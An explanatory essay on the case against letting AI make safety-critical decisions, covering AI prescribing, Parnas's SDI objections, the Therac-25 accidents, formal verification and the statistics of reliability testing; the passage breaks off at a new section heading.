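# The case against using AI for decisions that affect health, lives or large groups of people

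## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now read medical scans, steer vehicles and recommend treatments. Some engineers, scientists, doctors and governments advise against letting such programs make decisions in which an error could injure or kill someone, or harm many people at once. Their main reason is that nobody knows how to build a computer system that never fails, and AI is harder to check than ordinary software. Opponents reply that doctors and drivers make mistakes too, and that refusing to use a good machine can also lead to deaths. The dispute extends to engineering standards, health law and the rules on weapons.

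### An example: AI that prescribes drugs

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI program qualify as a prescriber of drugs if both the state concerned and the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of medicines, authorized it. Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems at Binghamton University, argued against unsupervised AI prescribing in December 2025 in The Conversation (2025), where academics write for the public. Fast Company Middle East reprinted his article as *Why AI errors are inevitable and what that means for healthcare*.

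Gershenson argues that symptoms do not reliably identify an illness. A fever can come from a respiratory or digestive illness, and a cold makes some people cough but not others. Two patients with the same entries in their records may therefore need different drugs. A program that has only the records cannot tell these patients apart, so it will eventually give one of them the wrong drug. Gershenson, whose laboratory studies how far such overlaps limit prediction, concludes that medical AI will keep making errors however much effort researchers put into it. When a program prescribes drugs, some of those errors will hurt patients.

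Gershenson grants that doctors also make errors, but when an AI misdiagnoses someone, it is unclear whether the software developer, the pharmacy, the insurer or the drug company is responsible. Gershenson adds that a person and a machine together tend to do better than either alone, so a doctor could use AI to list possible drugs and then choose among them. The article concludes that it is "too early" for AI to prescribe without human oversight, and that human supervision may "always be necessary" where health is at stake. These are different claims, and an argument that supports one may not support the other.

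### The argument in steps

Without the details about drugs, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can make software absolutely reliable.
2. AI is software.
3. So nobody can make AI absolutely reliable.
4. In some decisions an error can injure or kill, and some AI systems make decisions for very many people at once.
5. So AI should not make those decisions.

Several of these words have exact meanings in engineering. A *safety-critical decision* is one in which an error could injure or kill someone, such as which drug to give or when to brake. A system has a *failure* when it gives a wrong output, or gives none when someone needs one. Engineers distinguish the failure from what leads up to it. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, give the definitions from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics. A fault is an abnormal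 condition that may stop a unit from doing its job, an error is a gap between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure is operation in any way other than as required. Suppose a dosing program holds a wrong figure for one drug. That figure is the fault, and it can sit there harmlessly for years. The wrong dose that the program calculates from it is the error, and the failure comes when the program issues that dose for a patient. (Most writing on AI is looser and uses "error" for any wrong output.)

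*Reliability* is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of uses, in stated conditions. The conditions matter because a dosing program that works well for adults may be dangerous for infants. *Absolute reliability* means that the probability of failure is exactly zero.

To judge whether a system operates "as required", people need a *specification*, which is a precise written statement of what the system must do. For a simple dose calculator, it might be "ten milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and never more than 400 milligrams". Nobody can write a specification like that for choosing the right drug for a patient, which is one reason developers use *machine learning*. They fit a program to examples, such as past patients and their treatments, instead of writing its rules by hand. Most of the AI in this debate is built this way. ISO/IEC's *Artificial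 intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of checking AI.

### The missing premise

Steps 1 to 3 establish only that *p*, the probability that a system fails on any one occasion of use, is greater than zero. That is true both of a program that picks the wrong drug once in a hundred prescriptions and of one that does so once in ten million, so the argument as it stands counts equally against both. Yet over a million prescriptions, one should expect about 10,000 wrong drugs from the first program and most likely none from the second.

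The argument would also rule out pacemaker software, since every step reads the same with that term in place of "AI", yet hardly anyone wants surgeons to stop fitting pacemakers. It would rule out doctors too. An article on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US health agency, says machine learning systems are fallible "just as human decision makers are".

So the conclusion needs a further premise about how much risk is acceptable. It is more sensible to assume that people may accept risk up to some limit, and that AI exceeds it, than to assume that no risk of injury is ever acceptable. The second assumption would make the argument valid, but nobody could live by it, because leaving a sick patient without a prescription is also risky.

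In safety engineering, ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a particular context, given the current state of the art. By these definitions, a safe system can still fail occasionally. If *p* is the system's probability of failure and *t* is the highest tolerable probability, the argument must show that *p* > *t*, which is much harder to establish than *p* > 0.

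The limit depends on the stakes. Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering AI-written prescriptions for eight topical acne medicines in Utah in October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the company's chief executive defends the project by saying that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A person could accept that defense and still object to the same error rate in a program that prescribes blood thinners. The limit can also tighten over time. Once a safer method exists, people may stop tolerating the older one, which could be a doctor working alone.

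### Three claims about reliability

People who advise against AI often fail to distinguish three claims: that it is not perfect, that it is not reliable enough, and that nobody can show that it is reliable enough.

"Not perfect" means *p* > 0. One mistake proves it, and it is true of every system and every person.

"Not reliable enough" means *p* > *t*. Supporting that claim requires measuring a particular product in a particular use and comparing the result with a limit. In *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet*, Hiltzik (2026) reports such a claim by Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, about the health chatbots that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in January 2026. A newspaper columnist had given ChatGPT ten years of Apple Watch data and received a warning about his heart so dire that he went to his cardiologist, who told him he was in fine health. Topol looked at the data and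 called the warning baseless.

The false alarm proves that these products can make mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. To judge that, one would need to know how many other users got a false alarm and how many got a false reassurance. Topol calls for "much tighter testing", which seems the right response to this uncertainty. Any verdict on products from January 2026 will also soon be out of date, because their makers keep replacing them.

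"Cannot be shown to be reliable enough" is a claim about evidence. The system might be excellent, but nobody can establish that *p* is below *t*. Subhashis Banerjee raises a similar objection to offering AI to the general public. *When Machines Imagine* (Banerjee, 2025) says that AI "does not yet come with guarantees for correctness", and would leave it for now to exploratory research and to users trained in critical thinking. ISO/IEC likewise note that it is difficult to explain why a machine-learned function behaves as it does, or to guarantee its performance.

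This claim supports advice against AI only together with the premise that the burden of proof is on the people who want to use the system to show it is safe, rather than on objectors to show it is dangerous. Regulators already put this burden on manufacturers of new drugs. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, takes the same position on AI that practises medicine by itself. According to HealthDay, he wants it held to very high standards and doubts that it can "meet that burden".

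### Deciding, advising and designing

The advice concerns AI that *decides*, meaning that its output takes effect without anyone's approval. AI *advises* when a person must approve the output first. AI can also help *design* a system that then runs without it. ISO/IEC distinguish between using AI inside a safety function (one that keeps equipment in a safe state, such as an emergency stop), using AI to develop such a function, and using AI to control a machine that non-AI safety functions keep safe.

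People have more time to catch an AI's mistake when it helps build a system than when it makes the system's decisions. If an AI decides when to stop a factory press, a wrong decision can crush a worker's hand within a second. If an engineer instead uses AI to help write the program for the stop button, colleagues can inspect and test the program for months before a worker relies on it. They may still miss a mistake, which would then be in every press that runs the program.

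A single product can go from advising to deciding. In Nolla's Utah pilot, a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, so at that stage the AI advises. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month. A physician who reads a prescription a week late may notice a pattern of errors, but the patient has had the medicine by then. According to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, doctors at first reviewed every order from Doctronic, a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions in Utah, and its makers expected to move to full automation soon.

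### Never, not yet, or not without a person

Advice against using AI also varies in strength. Samantha Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Stevens Institute of Technology, comes close to "never" in Undark's *Don't Ask AI to Make Life-and-Death Decisions*. A professor who feared Alzheimer's disease had asked Kleinberg whether algorithms could tell her the best time to end her life. Kleinberg answered that AI cannot put a value on a single lived moment, and that the hardest decisions should stay with people. More accurate predictions would not meet that objection, so the argument depends only partly on AI being unreliable. But the same essay approves of letting a computer make a life-and-death decision in a fighter jet, where it intervenes to prevent a collision.

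Topol's advice is "not yet". He calls himself an AI optimist and expects much of the technology to be great eventually. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, holds a similar position on AI prescribing. KSL reports that he and other experts do not oppose it if the AI meets rigorous standards like those for doctors. This is more useful than "not yet" alone because it gives a condition under which the advice would no longer apply.

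Gershenson's main advice is "not without a person deciding", which leaves AI free to advise for as long as anyone likes.

The strength of the advice should match the claim behind it, but often does not. If an AI is not reliable enough today, that supports "not yet". It supports "never" only if there is some reason to think that AI cannot become reliable enough. AI will always be imperfect, but so will doctors, so imperfection alone is a weak basis for "never". Gershenson's "always" has this weakness. Overlapping symptoms may set a minimum error rate, but that minimum could still be lower than the rate patients would tolerate. A doctor working from the same records faces the same overlaps, and does better than the program only by adding something, such as an examination of the patient. A lasting obstacle to showing that AI is reliable enough would be a better basis for lasting advice.

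### Boiten's stronger version

Eerke Boiten, professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester, believes there is such an obstacle. He set out his case at the end of 2024 for BCS, the British Computer Society. Boiten spent his first twenty years of research on formal methods, the use of mathematics and logic to check systems against precise specifications. His case concerns AI built on large neural networks, which are webs of millions of simple units. Each unit turns weighted inputs into an output, and training sets the weights.

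Engineers cope with large systems, he argues, through compositionality: they understand the whole from the meaning of its parts and the way the parts fit together. They can then check each part separately and rely on the result when they reuse it. A neural network has no parts of this kind. The formula for each unit is exact, but it is little help in explaining what the network does. Engineers are left with testing the finished whole, and Boiten gives several reasons why that falls short:

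- There are too many possible inputs to try them all.
- Many of these systems can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a correct answer is evidence that the system can get it right, and no evidence that it will do so often enough.
- The entire network takes part in every computation, so testers have no meaningful measure of how much of it they have covered.
- Developers who retrain a network to remove one fault may introduce others elsewhere, and have no good way to find them.

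Boiten concludes that professional responsibility rules out current AI in "any serious application". This conclusion is broader than Gershenson's, since many serious applications endanger nobody's life. Boiten also sees less value in having a person in the loop. He thinks that person adds little, because they can explain the system's output only by reasoning through the input data from scratch.

He is more permissive in another respect. He objects to current neural networks, but thinks that hybrids which hold explicit knowledge, or which work with theorem provers, should be possible. He also accepts today's systems as components in limited roles where people can reliably detect and manage wrong outputs, and in fields like weather forecasting where everyone already expected probabilities.

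Boiten also forecast that more data and effort would bring only modest gains. AI has since improved far more than that, but his case about checking does not depend on the forecast. That case can be challenged on other grounds. A person may catch a program's errors without being able to explain its output, as when a pharmacist spots a tenfold overdose. Testers can also estimate a failure rate without trying every input, just as pollsters don't interview every voter, though this is a weaker reply when the tolerable rate is very low.

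The contrast with ordinary software is also imperfect. Boiten acknowledges that formal methods have had less success with some aspects of traditional systems, including security.

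## Why can't software be made free of errors?

Ordinary software still fails, even though engineers can take it apart and check the pieces, which Boiten says they can't do with neural networks. Computer scientists were arguing about how far anyone could trust software decades before the present debate about AI, most fiercely over a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), needed software to detect missile launches, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at them. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, joined a panel that advised on the computing. He resigned in June 1985 and gave his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense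 Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He did not object to weapons work as such, but he argued that nobody could write this software and have good grounds for trusting it.

### Small changes, large effects

Traditional engineering relies on continuous functions. A function is continuous if its output changes only slightly whenever its input changes slightly enough. If a beam sags 10 millimeters under one load and 20 under twice that load, an engineer can be confident that a load in between will make it sag by an amount in between. Too much load can snap the beam, so the engineer has to keep the load within the normal operating range. Within that range, Parnas writes, such a system has "no hidden surprises".

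A small change in software can have a large effect or none. Computers store programs as bits, each of which is 0 or 1. On the Intel-type processors in many computers, the instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. Changing that bit makes the program do the opposite of what its author intended, while changing a different one may have no effect. So a dosing program that gives the right answer for patients weighing 60 and 70 kilograms might still give a wildly wrong one at 65.

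Engineers usually can't test software in every possible case, because it has too many states (a state is one complete combination of the values a machine holds). They could test early digital machines this way because those had few states. They can also do so for much computer hardware, which consists of many copies of small circuits that can be tested exhaustively. Software has little such repetition. A program that only combines two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years. A third number would multiply that time by about four billion.

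Programmers divide software into small modules and check each one. Parnas favored this method, and in 1977 he began rebuilding a real Navy program that way to show that it could work. The project should have taken two to four years, but it was still going after eight. He concluded that such methods reduce errors but don't eliminate them, because people cannot foresee all the ways the modules will interact.

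Programmers produce usable software through what Parnas calls "a trial and error craft". Companies test a program, correct it, and release it once new errors are turning up slowly enough to satisfy the managers. Users then find more. Corrections can also introduce new errors. Adams's 1990 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, gives estimates that this happens in 5 to 50 percent of repairs. If a program starts with *N* errors and each repair adds *q* new ones on average, programmers must make *N* + *Nq* + *Nq*² + … = *N*/(1 − *q*) repairs in all. At the worst of those rates, 100 errors take 200 repairs. The process does end, but programmers can repair only the errors they find, which is the harder problem.

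### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government files.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using about 100 times the current needed for electron treatment. A filter then evened out and greatly weakened the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam could reach the patient without passing through the target and filter. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that block a machine from running in an unsafe state) to prevent this. The manufacturer,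 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the program of an even older machine.

On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, about the time the machine took to set its magnets. The program should have checked for corrections throughout that time, but a coding mistake made it stop after the first of several short delays. One part of the program therefore kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another part read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. Apparently no part of the program compared the two.

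The console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed, and the patient felt a second shock. Later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the overdose.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction, so the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will by typing fast. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after Hager told them this.

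A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a counter to record whether the turntable's position still needed checking, and zero meant that it did not. During set-up the program added one to the counter several hundred times. The counter occupied one byte and could not go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero. The program checked the position at every other value but skipped the check at zero. The operator happened to press "set" when the counter was at zero, and the patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

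AECL had been sure that none of this could happen. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It then claimed that its improvements had reduced the hazard by a factor of at least 100,000. Staff in Yakima believed that figure, and it was one of their reasons for ruling out an overdose when a patient there developed strange burns in December 1985. AECL told them that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, though it knew about the Hamilton overdose.

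Leveson and Turner believe that "there will always be another bug", but they reject the conclusion that engineers should keep software out of dangerous machines. They blame AECL for letting a single software error be enough to injure someone. The Therac-20 supports their view, because it contained the same fault as the machine in Tyler but had independent circuits that stopped the beam. Students at the University of Chicago kept triggering the fault with their clumsy corrections, and the only result was blown fuses. Although the accidents are good evidence that software has undiscovered faults, they are much weaker evidence that nobody should use it where lives are at stake.

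### A system that nobody could try out

Hospitals found the Therac-25's faults by using it. SDI would have had no such period of use, and Parnas's verdict depends heavily on this. He wrote that no large software system had ever gone into service without extensive testing in realistic conditions, and the only realistic test of SDI was a nuclear attack. The armed forces test aircraft software on the ground and in flight after even minor changes, and bugs still appear in battle. Programmers then fix them on the spot. Some had flown out to Navy ships by helicopter to do this, and others had left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam, but a missile attack would be over before anyone could fix the software.

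The programmers would also have had to guess what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of an attack. The programmers could not know which of their own computers and sensors would survive. SDI met none of the conditions under which Parnas had seen software cope well with broken equipment: failures that were rare, familiar and independent of one another, and a system with capacity and time to spare.

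These reasons are specific to SDI, which limits how far the argument applies to other systems. Parnas thought that the military software in daily use was probably incorrect, but he did not ask anyone to switch it off. Adams reports that Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that engineers could build reliable software if they knew all the requirements and could predict and control how the software behaved. His argument therefore applies most strongly to AI for rare emergencies, where nobody can rehearse or correct a mistake. Nuclear launch is the extreme case. The argument applies much less to AI that renews prescriptions, which doctors can try out on a few patients at a time.

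Parnas expected no help from the AI of his day, a term he said had two meanings. The first was any use of computers on problems that had previously required human intelligence. He admired some of this work but found no special technique in it that would transfer to SDI. The second was rule-based programming, in which researchers asked experts for their rules of thumb and wrote these into a program. He considered this dangerous because the experts' rules were incomplete and inconsistent, and researchers added a new rule whenever the program failed on a case, which made its behavior hard to predict. He trusted such programs even less than badly structured ordinary ones. He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so for some of SDI's tasks there were no experts to ask.

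Most of today's AI learns from examples, so the complaint about experts' rules no longer applies to it. Boiten's worry about retraining shows that the complaint about patching still does.

### The replies to Parnas

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the critics were presenting a political argument as computer science. In a letter of July 31, 1985 (McCarthy, 1985), he offered AT&T's telephone-switching program as a counterexample. By his figures, it had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with 6 to 10 million instructions and 4,500 interconnections for SDI. It had worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on, though it had never been through a "battle". For SDI, he wrote, programmers could prove parts of the software correct and test it in simulated battles more demanding than a real one. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft in his files,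 adds that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code.

No known law makes error-free software impossible. The closest is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. That rules out a universal checker, but programmers can still write a particular program in a way that lets them prove it correct. The claim that nobody can make software absolutely reliable is therefore about what people have managed in practice, and it is a safe claim because the hardware that runs the software can break.

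The telephone example is weaker. Adams quotes a letter to Congress from engineers at AT&T's Bell Labs, who wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it is first added to the network, however rigorously it has been tested. Telephone engineers also had years of use to learn from and fairly predictable traffic, and a failure usually meant a lost phone call.

A better reply, from McCarthy's working notes *Computing for SDI* (1985), is that a defense can deter an attacker without being perfect. In the terms used earlier, *p* > 0 does not show that *p* > *t*. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist who thought the software feasible, made the same point by asking how good is good enough. According to Adams, Parnas answered that to be good enough, "we have to know, with high confidence, how good it is". Parnas claimed that nobody could show the system to be reliable enough, and pointing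 out that an imperfect system can be useful does not answer that claim.

The panel that Parnas had left gave the most constructive answer. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software would be feasible within several years. It conceded that software faced fairly inflexible limits on complexity and reliability, and that nobody could run a full-scale test short of a war. The panel proposed designing the defense around those limits. Planners trust offensive missiles without having fought a nuclear war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, they can expect roughly that proportion in an attack. If groups of defensive weapons also worked largely on their own, testers could judge the whole defense from its parts. The panel found that tight coordination would have improved performance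 by only about 20 percent in certain cases.

This is good engineering advice, but it depends on the parts failing independently. Groups that run the same program share its faults, and an enemy who found a fault could exploit it in all of them at once.

In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took a view closer to Parnas's. Adams quotes its finding that there would be no way to ensure that the software did not fail catastrophically when first used. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputes that conclusion. The United States never deployed the system, so the disagreement was never settled in practice.

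### Can proof replace testing?

McCarthy's first suggestion was *formal verification*, a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only one. Suppose a program doubles a number by adding it to itself. Algebra proves that *x* + *x* = 2*x* for every *x*. But that proof applies to numbers with no upper limit, and a computer's numbers have one. In a single byte, 200 + 200 comes to 144, for the same reason that the Therac-25's counter returned to zero, so the program can give a wrong answer even though the proof is valid.

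Parnas objected to relying on proofs. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Long proofs that only their authors read tend to contain mistakes. Nobody knew how to prove that a program would work while unknown parts of its equipment were failing. Finally, SDI had no specification to check a program against, and if somebody wrote one, it might be wrong.

The last objection is also the main theme of *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), by the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Smith begins with a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large missile attack. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. Smith argues that proving the system met its specification would not have prevented the error,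 because the designers had not thought of the moon and so would have left it out of the specification.

Smith explains that every program is based on a model, a simplified picture that keeps some features of the world and drops the rest. The program and its specification are both written in terms of that model. A proof shows that the two agree, but it does not show whether the model fits the world, and Smith says there is no theory of that fit. He would rather call what a proof establishes "relative consistency" than correctness.

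A specification can go wrong even in arithmetic. Smith imagines a program that must take a number *C* and produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves that it does so, gives it 14, and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7, because the specification did not exclude 1. If the programmer then excludes 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14. There are many more ways to leave something out of a medical specification. The dose calculator described earlier gives ten milligrams per kilogram, up to a limit of 400 milligrams. A proof could establish that the program never breaks this rule, but if the rule doesn't account for kidney function, the proof would not help a patient whose failing kidneys clear the drug slowly.

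Simulation has the same gap because people build simulations from models too. If the designers forget the moon, the simulation will leave it out. The New York Times (1985) reported, however, that an officer who helped run SDI's battle-management work was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic testing.

Smith thinks this limit also applies to people, since they too reason from partial models. He observes that we do not ask people to be provably correct, only to be reliable and to use judgment when their instructions do not cover a situation. His argument is therefore a reason not to expect perfection from anyone or anything, but by itself it is not a reason to prefer a person to a machine.

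Leveson and Turner write that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Most computer-related accidents, they say, had come from mistakes in the requirements, such as failing to provide for a situation. If that is right, even flawless proofs that the code met its requirements would have prevented only a minority of these accidents.

### What verified software has achieved

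Programmers have since proved far more about software than Parnas had seen proved. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do, meets its specification. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler correctly translated the code into machine instructions, and that a small amount of low-level code was right. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

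Xavier Leroy addressed the compiler problem with CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested it and other compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all of them. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, where programs are rearranged to run faster, but none of this kind in CompCert, which is impressive evidence that proof works.

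Researchers did find faults in the CompCert compiler, in parts that its proof did not cover. One arose because the compiler correctly followed a model of a processor that left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Patients and traffic are much harder to model than a computer chip, which should be about as easy to model as anything because it is man-made and has a published manual.

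### Proofs too long to read

Even seL4 was roughly a thousand times smaller than the program planned for SDI. Length looks like a weaker barrier now, partly because of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean's developers say its mathematics library, Mathlib, contains over a million lines.

Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013 after seeing what his debugging program could become, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean's kernel, a small piece of software, checks each step of a proof, so nobody has to read the whole proof. This largely answers Parnas's worry about long proofs that only their authors read.

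The proof of seL4 took about 23 lines for each line of program. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would need roughly 230 million lines of proof and, at the seL4 team's pace, about 23,000 person-years of work. Interactions between the parts of a large program might raise both figures.

So the main obstacle is labor, and AI is reducing it. Lean's developers list AI-assisted proofs of previously open problems among the events of January 2026, and in December 2025 they began work on a framework for verifying software. AI is well suited to writing proofs because its unreliability does little harm. Lean's kernel rejects a bad proof, and the programmer loses only some computing time. The AI helps to design the system but makes no decisions once the system is running.

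Lean's developers advertise that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" in mathematics and in the verification of software and hardware. The claim is nearly fair for mathematics but too strong for software. Pythagoras's theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Smith noted that mathematics is a special case because its subject matter is the models themselves. For software, the kernel can guarantee that a program meets its specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification describes what users need. An AI could draft the specification too, but a person would still have to read it and notice any omissions, such as a specification for a missile-warning system that doesn't account for the moon.

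## Can testing show that a system is reliable enough?

Engineers can also look for omissions in a specification by running the system in the conditions where people will use it and counting its failures. This doesn't require knowing how the system works, so it suits neural networks, which Boiten says nobody can check part by part. How much testing they need depends on *t*, the highest probability of failure that people will tolerate.

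Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the uncertainty about when software will fail comes from its inputs, because nobody knows when the next one that triggers a fault will arrive. This is why we can speak of a probability of failure even though an ordinary program that gets one input wrong will get it wrong every time.

### Targets in use

Engineers state reliability targets in two ways. For systems that act only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, they set a *probability of failure on demand*. For systems that work continuously, they set a rate of failure per hour. Littlewood gives examples of both. The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands. Flight-control systems in airliners have a target of one failure in a billion flight hours, and people have mentioned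 one in a trillion hours for some railway systems.

The standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the failure limit for each level and how long a system must run without failure before testers can be 99 percent confident that it meets the limit. The years in brackets are for a single machine running day and night.

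| SIL | Failures per demand must be below | Demands without failure | Failures per hour must be below | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 46 | 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 (52 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 460 | 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million (525 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 1 in 10 million | 46 million (5,250 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 1 in 100 million | 460 million (52,500 years) |

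Testers can reach every figure in the third column, at least if they can simulate the demands. For continuous systems, testing to even the least strict level would take one machine about 50 years.

### What a run without failures proves

These numbers come from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and one trial has no effect on the next. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that comes to less than 5 percent, a system this bad would very probably have failed by now, so testers who have seen no failure can reject the idea that it is this bad. To find how many trials they need, they solve

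(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. After *n* trials without failure, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is no more than 3/*n*. For 99 percent confidence, they replace 0.05 with 0.01, and the 3 becomes 4.6.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 4,600 for 99 percent confidence. Showing with 99 percent confidence that it fails no more than once in a billion hours takes 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which is about 525,000 years.

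The same formula applies to small trials such as the Utah acne pilot. Suppose each patient gets one prescription. If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, the company can claim an error rate below 3 percent. If the first 500 are all correct, it can claim a rate below 0.6 percent, or one in 167.

A system that only just meets the target has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3/*p* trials without a failure, so testers would nearly always reject it. A system with a tenth of the target failure rate passes about 74 percent of the time. If testers see one failure and leave the system as it is, they need about 4.7/*p* trials in all. If they repair it, Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat the result as a new program and start counting again, because the repair may have added a fault.

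The original target for the software at Sizewell B was one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and a second look at the rest of the plant found that this would be enough. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test on the scale of 46,000 demands after the software was licensed, which shows that testing on that scale is feasible.

### A million years of testing

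The best-known calculation for continuous systems comes from two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a target of one chance in a billion that a system fails during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target will run for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so testers with one copy should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they should expect to wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

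Computing has become far cheaper since then. A million simulated copies could complete ten billion hours of testing in about 14 months. But the result would apply to the real system only as far as the simulation matched the real world.

### Why debugging records don't help much

Programmers fix bugs as they test, so they have a record of how much the program improves. Projecting this improvement forward does not avoid the need for thousands of years of testing, because the last bugs would take too long to find. Butler and Finelli made such projections with data from an experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would meet the flight target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 100 trillion inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years.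 Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood found diminishing returns in every set of debugging data that his research center had analyzed. In one military-style command and control system, programmers had seen 40 failures after 6,380 seconds of testing, and could expect the program to run for 289 seconds before the next. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, nearly 12 times as much testing, the expected time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds.

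This happens because testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one improves the program less. Littlewood cites IBM data from 1984 in which about a third of the faults in large systems would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these makes almost no difference, but a program with a thousand of them would fail about once every five years.

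Makers of driverless cars keep a similar record of "disengagements", when a human driver takes over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, think the trend in disengagements is useful for planning but a poor basis for claims about safety. That seems right, because a falling trend is good evidence that a system is improving but much weaker evidence that its failure rate is far below any that testers have measured.

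### Do separately written programs fail independently?

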